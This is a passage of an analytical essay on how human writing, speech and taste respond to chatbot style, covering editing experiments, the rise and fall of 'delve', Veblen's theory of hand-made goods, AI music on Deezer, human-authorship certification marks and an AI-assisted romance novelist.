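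Each editor was told to imagine a professor who would judge whether the article was authentic. Before editing, they saw two other articles that showed the model's current style. In the first round, these were unedited GPT-5.2 articles. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 received the previous editor's changes and explanations and applied the same strategies to two articles from other chains. If one editor added slang, for example, the next would see articles with slang. Editors worked sentence by sentence, explained every change, and then said whether their version read more convincingly as human writing than the one they had received. A chain stopped early if two editors in a row said no.

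No chain stopped early. Only five of the 105 editors said no, and three of those had changed nothing. Three of the five were in the last round, but this is only slight evidence that editors were running out of ideas. If the five had been scattered at random, at least three would have landed in the last round about 5% of the time.

The editors' judgments are weak evidence that their changes worked. In rounds two to five, 80 of 84 people said they had made the article more human, although in nearly every case an earlier editor had already done so. People who have just spent twenty minutes on a task tend to think it went well. Nobody else compared the versions, so we don't know whether a reader would find the fifth more human than the first. The experiments with online profiles showed that people can be wrong about what human writing looks like.

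The articles' vocabulary became less varied over the rounds of editing. Mezeklieva could imagine this happening if editors all settled on the same safe words, but also thought they might reach for rare words that a model would avoid. Each article's score was roughly the number of words it runs before repetition brings the share of different words down to 72%. Scores started between about 115 and 290, and the average fell by about 10 points per round. In a 200-word article near the top of that range, 10 points amounts to one or two fewer distinct words, so nobody would notice one round's change, but the losses added up. The vocabulary also shrank when Mezeklieva joined all the articles from a round together, so the editors were not replacing lost words with different ones in different articles. Sentence complexity did not change. Errors became somewhat more common in the early rounds and then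 levelled off, but this trend was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Many editors said they had chosen plainer words, shortened sentences or cut examples. One said perfect punctuation was the first giveaway of machine text. To see whether such reasons changed over the rounds, Mezeklieva converted each explanation into numbers, so that similar explanations had similar numbers, and identified the five main ways the explanations differed. One of these separated editors who reorganized the article from editors who corrected spelling.

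None of the five dimensions rose or fell steadily. Three seemed to move one way and then back, as they might if editors were reacting to a model that had caught up with them. However, the improvement in fit was too small by two standard criteria to justify the more complicated curve. The five dimensions also captured only 19% of the variation in the explanations, so the editors' reasons could have changed in ways this analysis missed.

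The experiment had no comparison group, so the shrinking vocabulary could be an effect of five people editing an article in turn and have little to do with machines. Mezeklieva suggests adding one group that edits without trying to sound human and another that faces a model that never adapts.

The editors also had no way to coordinate. Groups that use language to set themselves apart usually invent words together, as thieves and prisoners have done with their slang. A word invented by one editor alone would just confuse the professor. Mezeklieva thinks simplification may have been the most common change because it was the easiest to make alone and in a hurry. If so, writers with more time, or a community to write for, might produce something more inventive.

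### The rise and retreat of "delve"

Outside the laboratory, people have both adopted chatbots' words and dropped them. Published writing is poor evidence that people have adopted them, because a chatbot may have supplied the words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a study of 4,820 student reports in which vocabulary, formality and tone shifted after ChatGPT appeared. GPT's rewrites of older reports showed several of the same shifts, so the students may have picked up a new style or handed in text written by a chatbot.

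Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their latest revision covers 737,083 hours of podcasts up to April 2026, limited to episodes that software classified as unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favors, they estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They combined words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, weighting them to match the favored word's frequency in earlier years. The table shows how far the use of "delve" differed from that estimate.

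| Podcasts about | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Any subject | +9% | −35% |

The margin of error for the rise in science and technology podcasts runs from 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts, "delve" did not become more common. When Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in various earlier months, use of the words typical of ChatGPT did not jump, so an older trend is an unlikely explanation.

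They also ran an experiment on how such words spread. A chatbot played a picture-guessing game with 496 people and consistently used one of two names for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The effect was about as large as when people pick up words from one another in conversation. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, so surveys that ask people whether they have started to write like AI may be unreliable. Because the delay was only three minutes, the experiment shows little about how long the habit lasts.

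In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers submitted between 2018 and 2024 to arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. The use of "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to fall around April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly named such words as signs of ChatGPT. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising, while the use of "is" and "are", which it tends to use less often than people do, kept falling.

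Geng and Trotta conclude that authors avoided words that had acquired a bad reputation. They note that the paper that singled out "significant" had only 11 citations, while the two that named the other words had 87 and 58. But "significant" is so ordinary that few authors would find it suspicious even if they had read the paper.

Other researchers blamed the fall on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop. Their timing argument is good, but it doesn't show that authors changed their own prose. Authors may have kept using a chatbot and deleted the notorious words, or told it to leave them out. When Geng and Trotta gave GPT-4o mini a similar instruction, the words became rarer but did not disappear.

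The podcasts are better evidence of avoidance. Speakers in all four groups ended up using "delve" less than they originally had. If they had only stopped picking the word up from chatbots, they should have returned to their old rate. They were probably not imitating later GPT models, which use "delve" less than people do, because Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. More likely, people dropped "delve" after hearing that it was a chatbot's word. The size of the drop is uncertain. The estimate for podcasts on any subject is 35%, but it could be as little as 7% or as much as 57%.

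"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which ChatGPT also favors, remained more common in science and technology podcasts than they would otherwise have been. But "showcasing" became less common in scientific abstracts, whose writers were more likely to have seen the lists of suspicious words. Podcast guests have probably heard jokes about "delve" but not read the lists. People seem to keep using words they picked up from AI until they learn where the words came from.

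However, well-known tells can still appear in published papers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* is about the rise of antithesis, the pattern behind "not X but Y", in papers on language technology. Researchers in this field should be especially likely to know that it is a tell, although chatbots may have drafted some of the papers.

### Three forecasts

These findings bear on three forecasts about style. Read expects taste to keep moving away from whatever machines do. He points out that em dashes and "not X but Y" would have passed for good prose five years ago but now attract derision on social media. He asks how long it will be before readers prefer run-on sentences. Yakura and colleagues worry that human language will absorb machine style and become more uniform. Mezeklieva began from the hypothesis that models will copy each new habit people adopt to seem human,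 so that no marker of human writing lasts.

| Forecast | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Taste moves away from machine style | In blind tests, readers like the same old chatbot passages less each year |
| People absorb machine style | Unassisted speech moves towards chatbots' wording, especially where nobody has named a tell |
| Models copy human markers | Habits that people adopt to seem human soon appear in ordinary chatbot prose |

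#### Does taste move away from machines?

Nobody seems to have tested Read's forecast directly, which would require repeating the same blind test of preference with comparable readers in different years. Readers preferred the machine's work in both the poetry experiment of 2024 and the short-story experiment of 2026. This gives no sign of a turn in taste, but the two experiments used different texts, readers and models. Readers could have grown tired of chatbot style while the models got better at writing stories.

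A proper test would show the same pairs of human and chatbot passages from 2023 to new readers every year. If readers chose the chatbot's passage 55% of the time at first, detecting a fall to 50% would take about 1,560 independent choices each year, which an online experiment could easily collect. Adding passages by current models would show whether any decline also applies to newer machine writing.

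The evidence about "delve" and the em dash concerns what people write, which can differ from what they like. Miranda still likes the em dash, and Mezeklieva's editors were trying to convince a professor, not to write prose they admired. Writers may avoid a tell for fear of being accused of using AI long before readers find it ugly. Readers' dislike may also come first, since "AI;DR" began as a way for readers to express contempt. Read's forecast also depends on readers knowing which style is the machine's, and ordinary readers often mistake machine style for human style and vice versa.

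#### Does human language absorb machine style?

This forecast has the best evidence behind it, but the effect is narrow. Yakura and colleagues examined 3,535 words. Of the 36 that ChatGPT favors most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, and the typical word in that group peaked at about 50% above its expected rate. The average change across the whole vocabulary was less than a seventh of the average change for those 36. Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't decline. People have therefore picked up some of the words it favors, most of them fairly rare, but they haven't begun to talk like a chatbot in general.

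Assisted writing has changed much more. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that LLM rewriting reduced the variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%. Morteza Dehghani, one of the researchers, told Axios that even people who don't use LLMs start to write like them because they want to sound powerful and influential. He may be right, but the study's figure covers only texts rewritten by an LLM, so it doesn't show whether reading such texts changes how people write.

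People can keep picking up some words from chatbots while avoiding others. If they avoid only the well-known tells, their speech will keep drifting towards that of chatbots in ways nobody has noticed. A list of tells may even help other machine vocabulary spread, because a writer who has removed "delve" and the em dashes may assume the rest sounds human.

#### Do models copy each new marker?

Models can imitate human quirks when they are trained or prompted to. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on Junot Díaz's books reproduced his fragments, slang and parentheses, and all three expert readers of one passage thought it closer to his style than a trained writer's imitation. In Mezeklieva's experiment, GPT-5.2 made edits similar to one editor's when given only a prompt containing that editor's changes. Mezeklieva also cites David and Gervais (2025), who trained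 a text generator on a detector's feedback and reduced the detection rate to nearly zero. Any method that reliably recognizes human writing can be used to train a model in the same way.

Disguised machine text could also spread human markers unintentionally. According to TechRadar's *AI vocabulary is creeping into research written under human names*, rewritten machine text is entering the scientific record as human writing. A model trained on such papers would learn from the disguised text as an example of how people write.

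The forecast fits people who set out to deceive much better than it fits ordinary chatbots, which may not copy human markers by default. Companies have made their models use "delve" and the em dash less, but removing an embarrassing habit is easier to justify to customers than adding typos or run-on sentences. Read sees no technical barrier to imitating awkward human prose, but he thinks it would bring little profit because paying customers want smooth paragraphs for cover letters and book reports. So far, readers who have learned what to look for can still recognize ordinary chatbot prose.

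Even if models copied every marker, people could keep replacing them. Mezeklieva cites a 2026 paper by Lau and colleagues, who interpret "brain rot", the absurd and fast-changing slang of young people online, as a way of staying ahead of AI. Slang works this way only when a group adopts it together, which the Amsterdam editors could not do, and it would be out of place in a scientific paper or a job application. Verlan, a French slang that reverses syllables, shows how speakers can keep changing their words. They turned "arabe" into "beur", and later reversed "beur" to make "rebeu".

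## Hand-made goods, streamed music and certified books

Max Read predicts that readers will come to prefer rougher prose because machines write smoothly. Something similar happened with some manufactured goods in the nineteenth century. Once machines could make goods more neatly and far more cheaply than craftsmen, some wealthy buyers began to prize the irregularities of hand-made ones. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that these buyers really valued the higher cost.

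### Veblen's spoons

Veblen compares a hand-wrought silver spoon worth $10 to $20 with a machine-made aluminum spoon worth 10 to 20 cents. The cheap spoon is usually at least as good to eat with. He argues that beauty doesn't explain the difference in price, because silver costs about a hundred times as much as aluminum without being much more beautiful. If close inspection revealed the hand-wrought spoon to be a clever machine-made imitation, he thinks its value to the owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would immediately fall by 80% or 90%, even though it looked the same as before.

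Veblen concludes that much of the pleasure people take in expensive things is pleasure in their expense, which they sincerely experience as beauty. Spending more than a thing's practical use requires, which he calls "conspicuous waste", shows that the owner can afford it. Buyers may not intend to show off. They learn the habit from others and apply it even to underclothes and kitchen utensils that no visitor sees. For example, nobody of good taste praised candles when they were the cheapest form of lighting, but about thirty years later, when oil, gas and electric lamps were available, well-bred diners found candlelight softer.

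Hand labor is a more wasteful way to make most things, so signs of hand labor, usually small imperfections, become signs of quality. An object with too many imperfections looks badly made and one with too few looks machine-made, and both look cheap. Recognizing the right amount takes training, and Veblen says that people without it often prefer machine-made goods for their perfection.

The critic John Ruskin and the designer William Morris campaigned for a return to handicraft, and Veblen describes their taste as an "exaltation of the defective". He thinks much of their campaign would have been impossible before the more perfect goods became the cheaper ones. His main example is the Kelmscott Press, which Morris founded in 1891. It printed books for modern readers in medieval-looking type, with obsolete spelling, and bound them in limp vellum with thongs. It also limited its editions, which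 guaranteed that each book was scarce. Veblen accepts that such books may well be beautiful. He claims only that a kind of beauty is unlikely to become fashionable among the rich unless it is also expensive.

Veblen gives examples but no measurements, and the 80% to 90% is his guess. An owner who learns that a spoon is an imitation might also be angry at the deception, or might have cared about the person who made it. Veblen says that skillful work is pleasing to look at, though he doubts that this pleasure lasts if the object isn't expensive.

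The revival of handicraft did not displace machine production. The Kelmscott Press printed 425 copies of its Chaucer (1896) on paper, at £20 each, and 13 on vellum. A laborer would have needed months of wages to buy one, and the press closed two years later. Hand-thrown pottery, hand-woven cloth and hand-printed books survive as small trades selling expensive goods, while most people buy machine-made ones. If writing followed the same course, Read would be right about a minority of readers, and most people would go on reading machine prose.

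### Does the comparison hold for writing?

Parts of Veblen's account fit well with the evidence on writing. Chatbots have made smooth prose easy to produce, and some writers now leave mistakes in their work to show that a person wrote it. General readers slightly preferred ordinary chatbot prose, which trained writers rejected, much as Veblen's untrained buyers preferred the machine's perfect finish. But the disclosure penalty, about 6% in the largest set of experiments, is far smaller than the loss Veblen's imaginary spoon owner feels.

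A craftsman has to repeat the work for every spoon, but a novelist writes a book once and can sell any number of copies. At the rates Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers, 100,000 words would cost $25,000, compared with a median of $81 for a fine-tuned model. Spread over 10,000 copies, the human author costs $2.50 per copy and the model less than a cent. Over 500 copies, the figures are $50 and 16 cents. A popular human novelist can therefore sell at ordinary prices, and owning the book is no sign of wealth. Authors with few readers are much more vulnerable to cheap competition, unless those readers will pay a great deal, as Morris's customers did.

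Buyers also cannot see where a text came from. The imitation silver spoon that Veblen describes weighs less than a real one, and a trained eye can detect it. With a text, buyers have only the words to examine, and a fine-tuned model can imitate even an author's quirks. Roughness will therefore work as a mark of human writing only while few people bother to fake it. Buyers need a guarantee of origin from outside the text, just as a limited edition guarantees scarcity.

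Veblen's theory may also give the wrong reason for wanting human work. In *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, on the website of the British certification company Books By People, the actress Harriet Walter says she needs to know whether a book comes from another human heart or from an artificial brain. People don't need a spoon to express anything, but a reader may want to hear from another person. That reader might prefer a memoir its author wrote in a week to a machine-made one that took a year of computing, whereas Veblen's buyer would prefer the machine-made one because more was wasted on it.

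### Half the uploads and 1% to 3% of the streams

Music is the best place to look for a market where buyers can see a work's origin, because software recognizes AI-generated sound more reliably than AI-written text. The French streaming service Deezer has run a detector since January 2025 and has labeled AI-generated albums since that June. The detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the audio, which people usually cannot hear. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), it misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. On a busy day, when about 90,000 tracks of each kind arrive, that would mean about 180 missed AI tracks and fewer than nine wrongly flagged human tracks. Deezer's researchers acknowledged in a 2025 report, which Michigan Public (2025) describes, that the detector recognized only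 certain generators, so people could get around it. Deezer says it has since become better at recognizing unfamiliar ones.

The table tracks the uploads, using figures Deezer gave at the time, some of them reported by Michigan Public, Music Business Worldwide and The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

| Date of report | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all uploads |
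|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | nearly 30,000 | about 20% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | over 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| July 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

In October 2026 the number was still nearly 90,000, but these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Uploaders can use automated accounts to play their own tracks and collect royalties, and Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalog. If the 85% also held in 2026, AI tracks would account for between about 0.2% and 0.5% of genuine listening. Similarly, about a third of new uploads to Apple Music are synthetic, and they receive less than 0.5% of listening, according to Barmack's *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (2026).

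Low listening is weak evidence that people dislike AI music. Deezer keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, and says this is why such tracks get a low share of listening. Listeners have to search for these tracks or follow a link to them.

The comparison between uploads and streams is also misleading. Streams include plays of decades of older recordings, so new tracks by unknown artists would get a small share whether people or AI made them. Comparing AI tracks with human tracks that unknown artists uploaded in the same month would be more informative, but Deezer has not published that comparison. Many uploaders may not care whether anybody likes their tracks, since automated accounts will play anything. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public that his team had wondered whether the tracks belonged to a new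 musical scene or young people were switching to AI music. The team had found no sign of either by August 2025, and Moussallam described much of the material as essentially spam.

Some AI music finds an audience elsewhere. The Star reports that AI-generated bands on Spotify receive millions of streams, and that listeners aren't told how the music was made. *Latin and country surge in the US* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the data company Luminate found certain AI-generated tracks growing in popularity in the first half of 2026. A few successes among millions of tracks don't reveal much about average taste, but they make it unlikely that listeners reject AI music on hearing it.

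A streaming service could separate the effect of filtering from that of taste by recommending AI tracks and comparable human tracks to randomly chosen listeners, labeling the tracks for half of the listeners, and counting how often people skip or save each one. None of the companies named here has published such a test.

### Certificates of human authorship

Bookstores have no detector that labels AI-written books the way Deezer labels albums, so writers' organizations have begun to label human-written books instead. The Authors Guild, the largest American organization for professional writers, started its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and in March 2026 opened it to anyone with books published in the United States. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, Publishers Weekly reports. Britain's Society of Authors launched a logo that same month. *Should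 we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026) attributes the launch partly to the government's failure to act. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November.

To certify a book, an American author signs a license agreement, proves their identity to an outside company and pays $10 per title. Guild members pay nothing and skip the identity check. Each title gets a number in a public database, and authors need special permission to certify more than ten titles a year. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* relies on a legal declaration by the author and accepts only books published since 2020, on the grounds that machine-written books hardly existed before then.

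The Guild does not check the manuscripts for AI text. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Publishers Weekly that there is no reliable way to do so. That is too pessimistic about the best detectors, at least for ordinary chatbot prose. Rasenberger expects the fee and the procedure to deter scammers because they avoid effort.

Such a barrier works only if it burdens cheats more than honest authors. The $10 fee is the same for both and is trivial for a book that sells. The limit of ten titles a year is more effective, because it stops anyone from certifying hundreds of machine-written books under one identity. It does not stop an author who uses a chatbot for one novel a year and is willing to lie.

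The mark is more useful to readers when fewer people lie. Suppose that machines wrote 200 of 1,000 new novels, and that 30% of the human novels and 3% of the machine-written ones carry the mark. Then 240 human novels and six machine-written ones carry it, so a certified novel has a 2.4% chance of being machine-written. Of the 754 novels without the mark, 194, or about 26%, are machine-written. If only 1% of the human novels carried the mark, about 20% of unmarked novels would be machine-written, the same share as among all novels, so a missing mark would be no reason to suspect a book. If machine-written novels carried the mark as often as human ones, it would not help readers tell them apart. Nobody knows the true rates, and if the mark helped to sell books, dishonest authors would have a stronger reason to use it.

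*What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), an essay by one of the Canadian program's organizers, argues that critics worry too much about absolute proof. This is partly fair, because a signed declaration makes lying riskier, but it proves no more than the assurances Thélyson Orélien gave his publisher.

Books by People, the company whose website quotes Walter, tries to check more. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*, a Norwegian news item, publishers must register and give an interview, and the company then examines each book's manuscript history and rights agreements and does what it calls a signature analysis. In October 2026 the company announced that the UK Intellectual Property Office had registered its mark, which looks like a fingerprint. 中央社's *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a Taiwanese report, says that five publishers had joined and that the first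 stamped books should appear by the end of the year. It also warns that registering the mark does not mean the government checks any book.

Other companies sell software that records how a writer types and revises. Max Spero, the head of Pangram, objects that a cheat can retype a chatbot's text or have a program type it, according to a *WIRED* article summarized in Chinese in 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026). An honest novelist may work in several files and dictate notes on a phone, which would leave the software's record full of gaps. Spero sells a competing kind of evidence, but he is right about the retyping.

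All these organizations have to decide which uses of AI to allow. The Guild and the Canadian union let authors use a chatbot for research, brainstorming, outlining and checking grammar, as long as it does not generate the text. A novelist who asked a chatbot for a plot and wrote every sentence could therefore use the mark, but one who invented the plot and characters and had a chatbot write the sentences could not. This rule suits readers who care about prose, but it would surprise readers who care most about who imagined the story.

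### Coral Hart's 371 books

The best-known novelist who writes with AI is Coral Hart, the pen name of a South African writer. She had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI before she began using it in February 2025. By October 2026 she had published 371 titles, many of them romances, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP.

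Hart chooses the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system drafts the whole book in one sequence. Further AI passes repair the structure and catch errors, such as a character whose eyes change color. A human proofreader removes any remaining signs of AI writing and rewrites some passages. Hart uses several models for different jobs, and she finds ChatGPT good at dialogue but terrible at prose. She says that simply asking a chatbot for a book would produce trash.

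By her own estimate, she has sold more than a million copies, and she has earned more than $1 million so far in 2026. That is an average of about 2,700 copies per title, though a few books may have sold well and many poorly, since one reached Amazon's top 100. At the rates in Chakrabarty's experiment, paying a human to draft a 100,000-word novel would cost about $9 per copy at those sales, which is more than the price of most self-published romance e-books. Hart's lower costs let her write for small groups of readers, whom she identifies through market research.

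These sales numbers come only from her, and no outside source confirms them. She may well be telling the truth, but she has an interest in the numbers because she has trained several hundred people in her method and is about to sell software to authors who use AI.

Hart argues that her sales prove her books are good, because readers return bad ones. But most of her customers probably don't know she uses AI, because she mentions it only when a sales platform requires it. In November she told the *Guardian* that she publishes under 21 pen names and advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Her sales therefore resemble a very large blind test without a comparison group. They are decent evidence that many romance readers will buy and finish books that a machine drafted and a person planned and corrected, but not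 that the same readers would choose those books if the covers named an AI as the author.

She asks whether people who need a label before they hate a book really hate the book or just hate AI. Veblen's spoon owner would also have to admit to disliking where the spoon came from, since the spoon itself did not change. But it is not irrational to care about where something came from, and the advice to keep quiet suggests Hart expects some customers to care. If disclosure made no difference to sales, authors would have little reason to hide their use of AI.

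The Authors Guild (2026) has also noticed that machine-written books are improving. It says in its annual report that most of those on Amazon in 2023 and 2024 were easy to recognize as scams, such as knockoffs with the same title as a new release, and that the number of AI-generated books "skyrocketed" in 2025. Unlike buyers of the knockoffs, who were deceived about which book they were buying, Hart's customers get the romance they wanted, though they didn't expect its author.

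### What people say they want

In surveys, most people want to know when a machine made something. The largest survey among these sources is about music and predates the latest rise in uploads. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer between October 6 and 10, 2025 (Deezer, 2025). Of those, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 52% did not want it in the main charts beside human work. Among the 6,791 who used streaming services, 73% wanted to know whether a service was recommending such music to them, and 45% said they would like to filter it out.

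Deezer also reports that 97% of participants could not tell AI music from human music after hearing two AI songs and one real one. Somebody guessing would get all three songs right one time in eight, so about 12% should have succeeded by luck. If only 3% did, either the participants must have been misled in the same direction, as readers of ChatGPT's poems were, or Deezer must mean something else by telling the difference. With only three songs, a single convincing one could have fooled nearly everybody, so the result does not show that listeners hear no difference.

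Many people already seem to listen to some AI music. According to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*, 43% of users who switch to Deezer from another service already have AI tracks in their playlists. One track is enough to count, so the figure is compatible with AI music's tiny share of listening on Deezer and Apple Music. If a typical user brought 500 tracks, and one track in 900 were AI-generated, about 43% of users would have at least one. The figure also doesn't show that those users are hypocrites, because most services had not told them which tracks were AI-generated.

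There is less evidence about what people do when they know a work is AI-made, and it points to a weaker preference for human work than the surveys do. It comes mainly from Abel and Johnson's bidding experiment and the continued sales of Orélien's novel, and neither closely resembles an ordinary purchase. Survey respondents don't have to spend any money, and a question about labels tends to encourage them to say yes. Someone can also sincerely want a label on every song and then ignore it, as many people do with nutrition labels on food.

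Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results. This will give a better measure of demand, because the company can compare the 45% who said they wanted a filter with the share who turn it on. A low share would be ambiguous, since people seldom change default settings and AI tracks are already missing from recommendations. If Deezer asked all new users to choose a setting when they signed up, the answers would reflect their preferences much better, because nobody would get AI music just by leaving a default unchanged.
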